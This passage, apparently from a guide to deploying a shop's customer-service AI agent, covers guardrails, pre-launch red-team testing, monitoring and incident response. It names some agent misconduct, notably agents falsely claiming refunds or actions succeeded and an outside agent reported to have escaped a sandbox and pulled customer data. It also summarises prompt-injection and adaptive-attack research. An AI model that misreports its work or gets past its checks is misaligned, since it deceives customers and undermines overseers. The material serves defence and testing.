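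The case for a guardrail is strongest for T3, because there is usually no attacker to adapt to the check. But invented policies are so rare that almost every flag will be wrong. Suppose that 4,000 conversations a day concern policy and the agent invents a policy in two of them. A strict source comparison with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 200 good replies a day and fewer than two bad ones. Reviewing these flags would waste the staff's time, so the agent tries once more instead. If the check flags the new reply too, the customer gets the exact wording of the help page and an offer to speak to a person. A customer who gets this by mistake loses very little. If the shop achieves that recall, about 36 invented policies a year will get through instead of 730.

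The same check covers promises about money. If the agent announces a refund in its reply, ordinary code confirms that the refund tool has paid that amount. This stops the agent from promising a payment that the tool has rejected.

Checking for T4 needs hardly any judgement, because the transcript email and the acknowledgements are fixed text. As GovTech Singapore recommends, software compares each message with its template and validates every link before the message is sent. For replies that the agent writes to confirmed addresses, the software also checks for runs of eight or more words copied from the customer's message, a gift message or a delivery note. This check would miss a paraphrase, but the limit on recipients still applies.

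| Threat | Guardrail | Setting | When it flags | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: data leak | Compare personal details in the reply with the customer's record | Any detail that belongs to someone else | Block, and a person examines the case | Send only a link to the account page |
| T2: undeserved refund | Fraud score on each proposed damage refund | About 5% of honest claims flagged | Staff decide | Staff decide |
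| T3: invented policy | Compare policy statements with help pages, and announced refunds with the refund tool | Strict, with up to 5% of good policy replies flagged | Try once more, then quote the help page and offer a person | Send a link to the help page |
| T4: deceptive email | Match fixed emails to templates, allow only listed links, look for copied text | Exact match for templates, eight words for copied text | Block fixed emails; the agent rewrites others once | Send nothing |

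The shop might add a general classifier for abusive or dangerous replies, although none of the four threats requires one. It should set the threshold high. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 100 wrong flags in 100,000 replies a day, so the first response to a flag should be a retry. The classifier still needs a row in the threat register and an owner, or nobody will notice if it starts flagging harmless jokes after an update to the agent's style.

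## Testing the defences before launch

The shop has chosen permission limits and guardrails for its four threats, but nobody has yet tried to get past them. The register already has a test for T1, an attempt to obtain another customer's order. Before running it, the team has to decide what counts as a failure, how many times to try, and how to tell whether the defence also turns away honest customers.

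### Turning a register row into a test

The team should write down the pass condition before the first run, because it is easy to excuse a failure after seeing it, for example by arguing that a stranger's first name isn't really a leak. For T1, the condition might be that no detail from another customer's record appears in a tool result, a draft reply or the final reply. If each test customer has an invented phone number and an order for an unusual product, ordinary code can search all three places for those details.

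A tester who looks only at the final reply could miss a serious fault. If the order tool returned a stranger's record and the personal data check then blocked the reply, the tester would see a refusal, even though T1's main defence had failed.

Each attack also needs a matching request from someone entitled to what they ask for. Otherwise, an agent that refused everything would pass every test.

| Threat | What the tester tries | What counts as a failure | Legitimate counterpart |
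|---|---|---|---|
| T1: data leak | To obtain another test customer's order | Any detail from that order in a tool result, draft or reply | A customer asks about their own order |
| T2: undeserved refund | To claim refunds that the rules forbid | Any payment that breaks a rule in the refund tool | A customer's parcel really is missing |
| T3: invented policy | To ask about terms that the help pages omit or contradict | A promise that no help page supports | A customer asks something a help page answers |
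| T4: deceptive email | To make the shop email a person who never contacted it | Any wording beyond the shop's fixed messages | A customer requests their own transcript |

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against indirect prompt injection, and its results show why the last column matters. With two of the filters, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model. The shop can measure its own wrongful refusals with a few hundred honest requests. If 15 out of 300 are refused, its best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

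Permission limits are easier to test because the team can leave out the model. The team assumes an attacker has already convinced the model completely, and sends the forbidden request straight to the tool, such as a request for another customer's order, a second refund for the same item, or a transcript sent to an unconfirmed address. Ordinary code should give the same answer every time, so one run per case is usually enough, and a single wrong answer is a bug. Timing is an exception, because two refund requests that arrive at the same moment may both pass a check that would have stopped the second one a minute later. The team should therefore test simultaneous requests as well.

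### Why one run is not enough

Any test that involves the model needs repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of programming tasks. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the agent configurations tested finished a task in some runs but not in others. Both papers measured whether agents could complete tasks, but there is no reason to expect agents' refusals to be more consistent.

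If an attack works one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and five runs have a 33% chance. If it works one time in a hundred, five runs will miss it 95% of the time. Five runs can therefore expose an erratic defence but will usually miss a rare failure. Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend a pessimistic measure, which counts a task as passed only if all of several runs succeed. By this measure, a defence that holds 95% of the time will pass a five-run test only 77% of the time.

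### 2,310 attacks on a research assistant

An evaluation by the chip company Nvidia and the security company Lakera is a good model for the shop's tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, November 2025) describes attacks on Nvidia's research assistant, an agent that searches the web and a document collection, summarises its sources, refines the summary and writes a final report.

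They wrote 22 threat scenarios, each specifying where the attack entered, what it was meant to achieve and how to score it. They prepared 21 attacks for each scenario and ran each attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored every run from 0 to 1 at each of the three writing stages to see how far the attack got.

To simulate hostile documents, they inserted the attack text directly into the search results. If they had instead planted a document for the search to find and the attack had failed, they would not have known whether the model had resisted the text or never received it. The shop can do the same by putting test text into the delivery note that the model receives.

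| Source of the attack | Average score after the first summary | Average score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Text the agent retrieved | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks in retrieved text had less effect as the agent reworked the report, probably because each stage returned to the user's request. Attacks in the request itself remained effective, since every stage was working on it. The shop shouldn't expect a dishonest customer's claim to become less effective as its agent works. It also can't count on an attack in a delivery note weakening, because its agent may reply after a single lookup.

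At least one attack succeeded fully in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including some where the average score was very low. Ghosh and colleagues then told the agent's final stage not to include links or text unrelated to the topic. This halved the average score in the scenarios they retested, but at least one attack in each still achieved the maximum score, which a shop that looked only at the average would have missed.

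In a separate experiment with 2,200 harmful requests, stricter prompt rules and a small guard model together reduced the share that succeeded from 24.0% to 3.7%.

The shop should change two parts of the design. The 2,310-run evaluation did not measure how the added instructions affected legitimate use, so the shop needs to test legitimate requests as well. The evaluation also relied heavily on a language model as judge. On a sample of 99 reports, the judge gave the same score as human reviewers 76.8% of the time, and when they differed, it more often scored the attack too low. The shop can use ordinary code to judge T1, T2 and T4. For T3, staff should reread a sample of the answers the judge passed, because any false promise it missed will be counted as a pass.

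The research assistant's only tools were for read-only search, and the evaluation left out long conversations and accidental failures. The shop therefore can't use the scores to estimate how often to expect an undeserved refund or an invented policy.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When attackers could revise their attempts after seeing the results, success rates rose above 90% for most of them.

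Some attackers were programs that proposed an attack, scored the outcome, kept the best attempts and revised them. Others were people, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

Later work has found the same gap, though its size varies. In the table below, the figures for Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign come from Nasr and colleagues. Ma and colleagues measured the others on agents that used GPT-4o-mini.

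| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0% | 28% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 13% | 33% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions | 3% | 6% |

Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard in 71% of cases, much more often than Ma and colleagues did. They used a different model, but they also gave their attacker the filter's confidence score, whereas Ma and colleagues' attacker learned only whether an attack had worked. The shop should therefore show visitors the same short message whichever check blocked a reply, and never reveal a score.

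Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the user left the agent to work out what to do from what it read. Against PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 54% of these tasks but only 17% of those where the user had specified everything. Customers often write vague requests such as "please sort this out", so the shop's tests should include them.

Defences outside the model held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to extract secrets from nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With a filter in the application's own code, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for T1, where code can look for known details, but it provides little evidence about T3, where the check depends on meaning.

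Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, but test results still depend on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, describes an attack in which 16 cooperating agents searched for text that would make a model call an unrelated tool. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and the full 320 attempts in 66%. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario, so a company that tested only with those attackers would have found no failures.

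These percentages don't predict real thefts. The unwanted actions were harmless, and the Gemini models ran without the external defences Google normally adds. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Few people who falsely claim a $50 refund for a broken vase will assemble 16 agents. But Ma and colleagues' attacker needed only a commercial model and six rounds of revision, which is within reach of someone hoping to repeat a refund fraud many times.

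A fixed test set therefore overstates safety, particularly if the developers used it to tune the defence. It is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. The shop can keep its fixed set for that purpose and also hire two testers who did not build the agent. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about the defences, which saves the testers from spending time working them out.

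If the testers fail to break the defences, the shop should record how long they tried and what they knew, and avoid writing "secure". *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, sets a good example. It reports that an automated adaptive attack made no progress against most of the configurations tested, but does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the attack may have failed to get started.

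### What a code and workflow audit adds

A tester who only talks to the agent may never find the conversation that triggers a flaw, but an auditor can read the code and work out which conversations to try.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) automated this kind of audit. The system reads an agent's code and settings and draws a graph of its components, known weaknesses and guardrails. It searches the graph for paths from an entry point to a dangerous operation, such as running a command or requesting a web address. It then tries each path in a realistic conversation of up to five turns and checks whether the violation actually happens.

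The system proposed 70 paths in five popular open-source coding agents and confirmed 44 of them as vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent on average. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The last step is worthwhile because a tool that only read the code might have reported the other 26 paths as flaws too.

One of the confirmed flaws was in Aider, a coding assistant that could request an internal cloud address mentioned in a project file. Aider asked the user to confirm the request, but neither the function that found the address nor the one that fetched it checked where the address led. Each function might have looked acceptable to a reviewer who assumed the other did the checking. The shop could have a similar gap if the transcript tool and the mail server each relied on the other to reject unconfirmed addresses.

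In a separate test on the OpenClaw agent, the system found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities, while the language model it used found at most two on its own. Because the system missed a quarter of the known flaws, an agent that passes the audit may still have vulnerabilities. Lv and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may not carry over to agents that don't write code. This kind of audit also won't detect contradictions between help pages.

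A shop that bought its agent usually can't see the provider's code, but it can audit its own order, refund and email tools. It can also ask the provider which auditor last examined that code, which version they examined and which findings remain open.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to obtain another customer's order and all of them fail. If such attempts really succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. In general, when every attempt fails, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

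At 20 attempts a day, a 1% failure rate would mean one successful attack every five days, which is far too often when each one leaks a home address. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs and still allow a successful attack every 50 days. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the upper limit would be about 1.6%, so the team can't dismiss a single failure as a fluke.

The runs also have to be independent. Sixty attacks repeated five times make 300 runs, but repeats of the same attack tend to end the same way. If they always did, the team would have only 60 independent results, and the upper limit would be 5%.

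Real attackers make the calculation even less reliable, because they choose attempts they expect to work rather than picking at random from the shop's test set, and they learn from each refusal and try again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

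If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded 38% of the time after ten attempts and 99% of the time after a hundred. The measured figures were lower, which suggests that some targets gave way after a few attempts while others withstood every attempt. The average hides this difference, and the shop doesn't know which kind of target its only agent is.

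An attacker who finds a wording that works will also reuse it and may share it. If that wording worked every time, 20 attempts a day would mean 20 leaks a day, whatever rate the shop had measured. The calculation is more useful for accidents such as T3, where customers aren't looking for a weakness, as long as the test questions resemble what customers ask. Against attackers, the shop has to rely mainly on permission limits.

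### Launch criteria for the four threats

The shop can now set a standard for each threat. The direct calls in the table are requests that testers send to a tool without using the model.

| Threat | What the defences must do | What honest customers must get |
|---|---|---|
| T1: data leak | Refuse every direct call for another customer's order; leak nothing in 300 varied attempts or to the hired testers | An answer to at least 97% of questions about their own orders |
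| T2: undeserved refund | Refuse every payment the rules forbid; stop automatic damage refunds at $2,000 a day | Automatic payment of at least 95% of honest damage claims that are within the caps |
| T3: invented policy | Miss no more than 8 of 300 invented policies; never announce a refund that the tool has not paid | An ordinary reply to at least 95% of questions the help pages answer |
| T4: deceptive email | Send nothing but fixed messages to unconfirmed addresses; include no customer's words in fixed emails | A transcript link for every customer with a confirmed address |

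For T2, testers need to confirm that the code still enforces its limits when they persuade the model. For example, after 40 automatic damage refunds of $50, the next claim should go to staff. Testers don't need to count how often they can persuade the model.

For T3, staff write 300 false promises and feed them directly to the check that compares replies with the help pages. The shop wants the check to catch at least 95% of them. A check that caught exactly 95% would miss 15 on average but might miss only 10 or 12 by luck, so the team can be 95% confident that the check meets the target for promises like these only if it misses eight or fewer. False promises that the agent makes up itself may be harder to spot, so the team should add any that turn up during testing to the set.

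### Releasing the agent in stages

Even a good result describes test customers, so the shop should let real ones in gradually.

| Stage | Conversations a day | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Whatever staff can handle | Write replies that staff check and send |
| 1% of customers | 200 | Answer questions and read orders |
| 10% of customers | 2,000 | Also send transcript links and pay refunds, up to $200 a day in total |
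| Everyone | 20,000 | Everything, within the full limits |

At 200 conversations a day, staff can read every one in three hours and 20 minutes if each takes a minute. Two weeks at this stage would produce 2,800 conversations. If none contained a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate would be about 0.1%, which would still allow about 20 leaks a day after a full launch. The small stage can't prove that rare failures are rare enough, but it limits how many people they hurt. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would reach one customer every five days at this stage, rather than 20 a day.

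Ghosh and colleagues recommend setting alert thresholds before deployment and preparing fallbacks such as a read-only mode or a return to an earlier version. In the shop's read-only mode, the agent would stop paying refunds and sending transcripts but could still tell customers where their parcels were. The team should practise and time the switch to this mode before launch.

The shop should delay the launch, or the next stage, in any of these cases:

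- A direct call gets past a permission limit for T1 or T4, even if the request seems unlikely in practice.
- Honest customers fail more often than the criteria allow. After launch, their complaints would put staff under pressure to loosen the checks.
- The provider has changed the model since the tests.
- Nobody on duty can switch off a tool without calling the provider.
- Someone relaxed a pass condition after seeing the results.

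If the tests for T2 fail, the shop can still launch without automatic refunds. T3 is harder to separate from the launch, but the agent could answer every policy question with a link to the help page until the check meets its target. Before each stage, the managing director reviews both the passed and failed tests and decides whether to accept the remaining risk for T1 and T4.

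## Monitoring the agent after launch

After launch, real customers replace the test customers, and the model and help pages will eventually change, so the shop needs to find out when one of its four threats occurs despite the defences. For each row of the register, the team asks what would look different if the threat were happening, which record would show it, who gets the alert, and what that person may do without asking anyone else.

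### Who notices first

Companies often learn about failures in their AI systems from outsiders. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analysed 480 AI incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. Internal monitoring probably detects a larger share than this, because a company that catches a fault early has little reason to publish it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) has a similar bias, since it collected incidents with documented harm. In 53% of its 36 real incidents, no alert fired, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was 72 hours.

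Meta took much longer to discover an attack in 2026, when hackers used its AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. The assistant could send locked-out users a password-reset link, but because of a bug, the system didn't check that the email address they gave belonged to the account. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that the abuse began around 17 April and that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, reports that hackers had by then been discussing the flaw on Telegram for some time, and quotes a former Meta researcher whose password had changed without warning.

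Meta could have spotted the abuse on the first day by counting the reset links sent to addresses that weren't on the account. That number should always have been zero. The count would have worked only if it ran in software separate from the faulty code.

Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an outside AI agent got into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a developer infrastructure company. A researcher said the agent had escaped from a test environment. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, but WorkOS noticed an unusual number of database queries only when the agent retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. An alert on query volume can catch someone copying a whole database, but it may miss a stranger who reads one home address, because that barely changes the total.

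Monitoring also has to cover ordinary mistakes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogued 199 incidents involving agents, of which 72 caused harm in real use. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injection. The catalogue may undercount attacks, because successful attackers try to stay hidden, but a shop that watched only for attacks would still miss much of what goes wrong.

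### A signal for each threat

A signal should come from a different component than the defence it is used to monitor. If the order tool stops checking whose order it is reading, its own records will look normal, so the shop compares the order database's log with the login system's log.

| Threat | Signal | Threshold | First response | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: data leak | The database log shows a read outside the verified account | One | The order tool switches off automatically | Duty engineer, by phone at any hour |
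| T2: undeserved refund | Damage claims in the payment records | More than 190 a day | Staff decide all damage refunds | Head of finance, the same day |
| T3: invented policy | Policy replies flagged by the source comparison; complaints about broken promises | Under 100 or over 300 flags a day; one confirmed complaint | The agent answers that subject only with a link to the help page | Support manager, the same day |
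| T4: deceptive email | The mail server's log shows anything but a fixed message going to an unconfirmed address | One | The agent stops sending email | Duty engineer, by phone at any hour |

For T1, switching off the order tool at the first sign of trouble does little harm. A false alarm that keeps the tool off for half an hour affects about 400 conversations, and those customers get a link to their account page instead. The shop also counts refused requests and slows down any visitor who reaches five in an hour.

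T2 needs a threshold on the total because a single undeserved refund looks like an honest one. The shop expects about 150 damage claims a day. If claims arrived independently, chance would push the count above 190 less than once a year. If a third of the 150 people a day who used to report missing parcels falsely reported breakages instead, the count would reach 200 and trigger the alert. A bad week for the courier would also trigger it, so a person investigates before accusing anyone.

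A slow increase is harder to catch. If the number of false claims per day rose by two each week, the count would pass 190 in about five months, but the shop would catch the increase only if it still compared the count with the launch figure. If it updated the baseline every week, the fraud would become part of the baseline.

For T3, the source comparison is expected to wrongly flag about 200 good replies a day. A count below 100 suggests that the check has stopped working, and one above 300 suggests a new model or contradictory help pages. The count doesn't include promises that the check missed, so the shop depends on complaints to find them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends matching each user's report with the record of what the agent did. If every complaint includes a conversation number, staff can find the promise and then search for other customers who received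 it.

For T4, the shop also counts incoming emails that fail the sender check. A sudden rise may mean that someone is forging sender addresses to pose as a genuine customer. Heaton reports that De Ceukelaire fooled chatbots this way.

### What goes into the log

These signals will tell the shop that something is wrong, but it needs a detailed log to find out what happened.

| Log entry | What it helps the shop find out |
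|---|---|
| The full prompt, including retrieved text | Whether a delivery note or an old summary misled the agent |
| Versions of the model, prompt, help pages and guardrail policy | Whether the trouble began with a change |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | What the agent did, whatever it told the customer |
| Each guardrail decision, with the score and the blocked draft | Whether a permission limit had already failed |
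| The user's account and how they proved their identity | Whose data the agent should have been using |
| One trace number for the whole request, with times | The order of events |

The trace number matters most when several components are involved. *Agent System Operations* (2026) gives a sample log of a refund request. The policy check approves the refund, a warning appears that the check's output has the wrong field names, and the next step logs an error. Someone who saw only the error would probably look at the wrong component first.

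*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent in live use that records which rules matched and its reasons for the final decision. A model's stated reasons can help an investigator choose where to look, but they are weak evidence of what happened. If they conflict with the tool results, the investigator should rely on the tool results.

The agent must not be able to change the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. At the shop, the server and the tools write the log to a separate account where they can add entries but not edit them. The engineers who maintain the agent can read the log but can't delete entries.

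### Volume, privacy and retention

If each prompt is 5,000 words long, the shop's 100,000 replies a day will produce about three gigabytes of text a day, or roughly a terabyte a year. The agencies acknowledge that such logs are often repetitive and hard to extract anything useful from. The shop can store its rules and help pages once per version and record only the version number with each prompt. If the rules and pages make up 4,000 of the 5,000 words, the log shrinks by 80%.

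Personal data in the logs is a bigger problem than storage. Ninety days of logs would hold 1.8 million conversations, so the log becomes a new asset under T1 and might attract thieves more than the agent does. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call, masks sensitive fields, and deletes records on a schedule that follows legal requirements. Staff access to conversations depends on their role, expires after a set time and leaves its own audit trail.

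Masking can hinder an investigation, because the shop can't confirm a leak if it has removed every detail that would identify the victim. Instead, the shop can replace names with customer numbers and keep the list matching numbers to names elsewhere, for the few people who investigate incidents.

How long to keep logs depends on how long a threat might go unnoticed. A company in Meta's position that kept logs for 30 days would have lost the first two weeks of the abuse. A customer may discover a false promise only when trying to return something months later. Reviewing old records can also reveal incidents nobody suspected. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing 141,006 stored evaluation runs. If the law allows it, the shop might keep full conversations for 90 days and tool calls, without the conversation text, for a year. It might then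 tell customers so in its notices.

### Rules, baselines, models and people

| Method | How it works | Where the shop uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Software alerts when a stated condition occurs | T1 and T4 | Finds only what someone thought to write down |
| Behavioural baselines | Software flags departures from normal activity | T2 | Needs rebuilding when the agent changes |
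| Model-based review | A language model reads finished conversations | T3 | A confident wrong reply can convince it |
| Human sampling | Staff read some of the conversations | Problems nobody foresaw | Misses rare failures |

Fixed rules are fast and take little compute, but generic ones may not help. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that withheld an answer after two tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The monitor took only a few millionths of a second per task, but once the agent had proper descriptions of its tools, most malformed calls disappeared and the monitor did worse than withholding answers at random.

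Baselines of normal activity can find patterns that nobody wrote a rule for. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested monitors on 2,823 runs and found that normal activity is specific to one set-up. A new model therefore makes the old baseline unreliable just when the shop most needs a warning, so the shop also needs fixed rules. The monitors in the study also missed agents that quietly gave up, while a simple check for task completion caught all seven such cases.

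Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared several monitors on simulated airline and retail customer service. They measured how often each monitor ranked a failed conversation as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing would score 50%. Treating longer conversations as more suspicious scored 74% for the airline but 46% for the retailer, where failed conversations were slightly shorter. A monitor that read the model's internal activity scored 79% overall, but a shop that rents its model can't use this method. A language model acting as judge scored 43%. The agent in this test failed about nine times out of ten, so the scores may not carry over to a shop whose agent usually succeeds. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such monitors to choose which conversations people read first, because most alarms are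 false when failures are rare.

Language models are also poor at spotting false success, where an agent claims to have done something it hasn't, such as issuing a refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In retail, 47% of the failures were false successes. A simple detector based on word frequencies detected them fairly well.

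| Conversations flagged | False successes caught | Flags that were right | What the shop would have to read each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 1,000 conversations |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 2,000 conversations |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 4,000 conversations |

Advani reports that the best language-model judge caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of conversations. Comparing this figure with the detector's exaggerates the gap, because nearly half the conversations in the judge's test set were false successes, so flagging 10% could have caught at most about a fifth of them. The ranking measure that Naagarajan and Streif used gives a fairer comparison, and the detector still did better on it, scoring 83% against the best judge's 64%.

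The shop has a better option for refunds, since its code already compares each announced refund with what the refund tool paid. Advani recommends such direct checks where the stakes are high.

A model can still help with questions that code can't answer, if the shop compares its verdicts with people's. Nubank had three analysts label between 90 and 888 examples for each question, then tuned the judge model's instructions to match their labels. On four questions, the tuned judges agreed with the analysts 73% to 89% of the time. One judge with hand-written instructions had been right 69% of the time, less than the 78% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. Monitoring models can also fail on misbehaviour unlike their training examples, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) adds that no fully verifiable examples exist to test them on.

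*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of teams with agents in live use relied mainly on human evaluation.

### How many conversations to read

Suppose a fault affects 50 of the shop's 20,000 conversations in a day, and staff read a random 1%. The chance that they miss all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. To raise that to 95%, they would have to read roughly 6% of conversations. At a minute per conversation, their daily reading time would rise from three hours and 20 minutes to 20 hours.

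Both figures hold only if the reader recognises the fault. A false returns deadline looks fine to a reader who doesn't know the real one. If readers spot only half the bad conversations they see, the 40% falls to 22%.

The chance of finding a fault grows each day it continues. If a fault affects 50 conversations a day, reading 1% of all conversations gives a 95% chance of finding it within six days, but by then it has affected 300 conversations. If it affects only two a day, reaching the same chance takes about 150 days.

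The shop can improve its chance of finding bad conversations by choosing which ones to read. If all 50 bad conversations concern policy, staff can read 200 of the 4,000 policy conversations instead of 200 from the whole day. This takes the same time and raises the chance of finding at least one bad conversation from 40% to 92%. But nobody would then read conversations on other topics, so the shop might spend half the time on policy conversations and half on a random selection.

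### The agencies' advice in a small company

The six agencies' guidance has a long list of recommendations on monitoring. The shop can follow many of them with ordinary code.

| The agencies recommend | What the shop can do |
|---|---|
| Monitoring changes to identities and privileges | Send an alert when anyone changes a tool's permissions |
| Comparing the agent's goals with an approved version | Check that the running prompt matches the approved text |
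| Flagging differences between what the agent intends and what it does | Compare announced refunds with actual payments |
| Using several independent monitors | Compare the agent's log each day with the payment company's and the mail server's |
| Combining human review with automated analysis | Read a daily sample as well as the alerts |
| Monitoring internal reasoning | Only what the provider makes available |
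| Watching live behaviour in real time | Leave this to software |

Monitoring the agent's internal reasoning would be of limited use even if the provider made it available. Advani found that the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, tended to contain arguments that an action must have succeeded instead of checks on whether it had. People can't watch the agent live either, because the shop averages 14 conversations a minute. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The shop's automatic switch-offs for T1 and T4 do this.

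The guidance doesn't include thresholds, staffing levels or an order of importance, so a small company could spend its first month on the wrong items. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that without ranking by severity, analysts spend as much effort on trivial anomalies as on critical failures. The shop already has a ranking in its register, so T1 and T4 alerts wake someone up and the others wait for office hours.

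### What to do when an alert fires

Microsoft advises companies to plan their responses in advance instead of improvising under pressure. Software can automatically limit how often a user can send requests or disable a feature, but a person should make the decision when users' safety is involved.

| Response | When the shop uses it | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down one visitor | Five refused requests in an hour | Nothing, except for that visitor |
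| Disable one tool | A T1 or T4 alert | Order details or emails |
| Hand one kind of request to people | A T2 alert, or a customer in danger or distress | Speed |
| Stop the agent | An unknown cause, or a failure that spreads beyond one tool | Everything except help pages and a contact form |

The duty engineer may take any of these steps without permission, because an engineer who fears blame for a false alarm will wait for more evidence while a leak continues. Only the managing director may restart a tool after a confirmed T1 or T4 incident.

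The shop can't hand every conversation over to its staff. At six minutes each, 20,000 conversations a day would take 2,000 hours, which would require 250 people working eight-hour shifts. If the agent stops completely, most customers will have to wait, and the staff on duty should take urgent cases first.

Before anyone edits the prompt or clears the agent's memory, someone has to copy the relevant logs, the running prompt, the tool settings and the saved summaries. The shop also suspends automatic deletion of these records. An engineer who fixes the prompt first may destroy the only evidence of what caused the incident.

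Removing the message that set off an incident may not be enough. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that deleting a malicious email leaves anything it planted in the agent's memory, and replacing the model leaves a malicious add-on in place. Different causes can produce the same sequence of tool calls, so the team may not be able to identify the cause from the log of those calls alone. If a false claim got into the shop's saved summaries, the team has to remove every summary it influenced before restarting the agent, or the problem will return the next time one of those customers writes.

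Meta's response is a useful checklist. The company disabled the assistant and the faulty code, cancelled all outstanding password links, and made affected users pass a security check. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and began reviewing similar account-recovery processes. Cancelling the links is easy to forget once the agent is off, but links it has already sent may still work. After a T4 incident, the shop would likewise cancel recent transcript links.

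The team then updates the register with the cause, the missing check and a new test that reproduces the failure. A person should approve each change. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a system in which live conversations go into a review queue and a set of cases for retesting, and never change the agent's rules directly. Once the new test passes, the shop restarts the tool for 10% of customers and tells the people affected by the incident.

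### When an alert stays silent

If a team never receives an alert, the threat may never have occurred. It may also be that the harm happened in a way the alert doesn't detect, that a software update broke the alert, or that the message goes to someone who has left the company.

For T3, the shop can tell some of these apart, because a day without any false flags means something is broken. The T1 and T4 alerts should almost never fire, so the shop needs to test them to find out whether they work. Once a month, an engineer can use two test accounts to create a mismatch in the database log, and send a non-standard email to a test address that the shop has never confirmed. The register should record whether each alert arrived and how long it took.

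If a customer reports seeing a stranger's order and the T1 alert did not go off, the shop has to fix both the leak and the alert. The order tool should stay off until both are fixed, because without a working alert the shop would learn that the leak had continued only if another customer complained.

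## Telling users what they are dealing with

A customer who sees a stranger's order has to realise that it shouldn't be there and know where to report it. The register's notice column is still empty, and the shop has to fill it with notices that customers will read on a phone while trying to find out where their parcel is.

### Five kinds of statement

Many companies put all their notices into one line at the bottom of the chat window, such as "Our AI assistant may make mistakes and we may record chats." Customers need these facts at different moments, so a separate sentence for each is better.

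| What customers need to know | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
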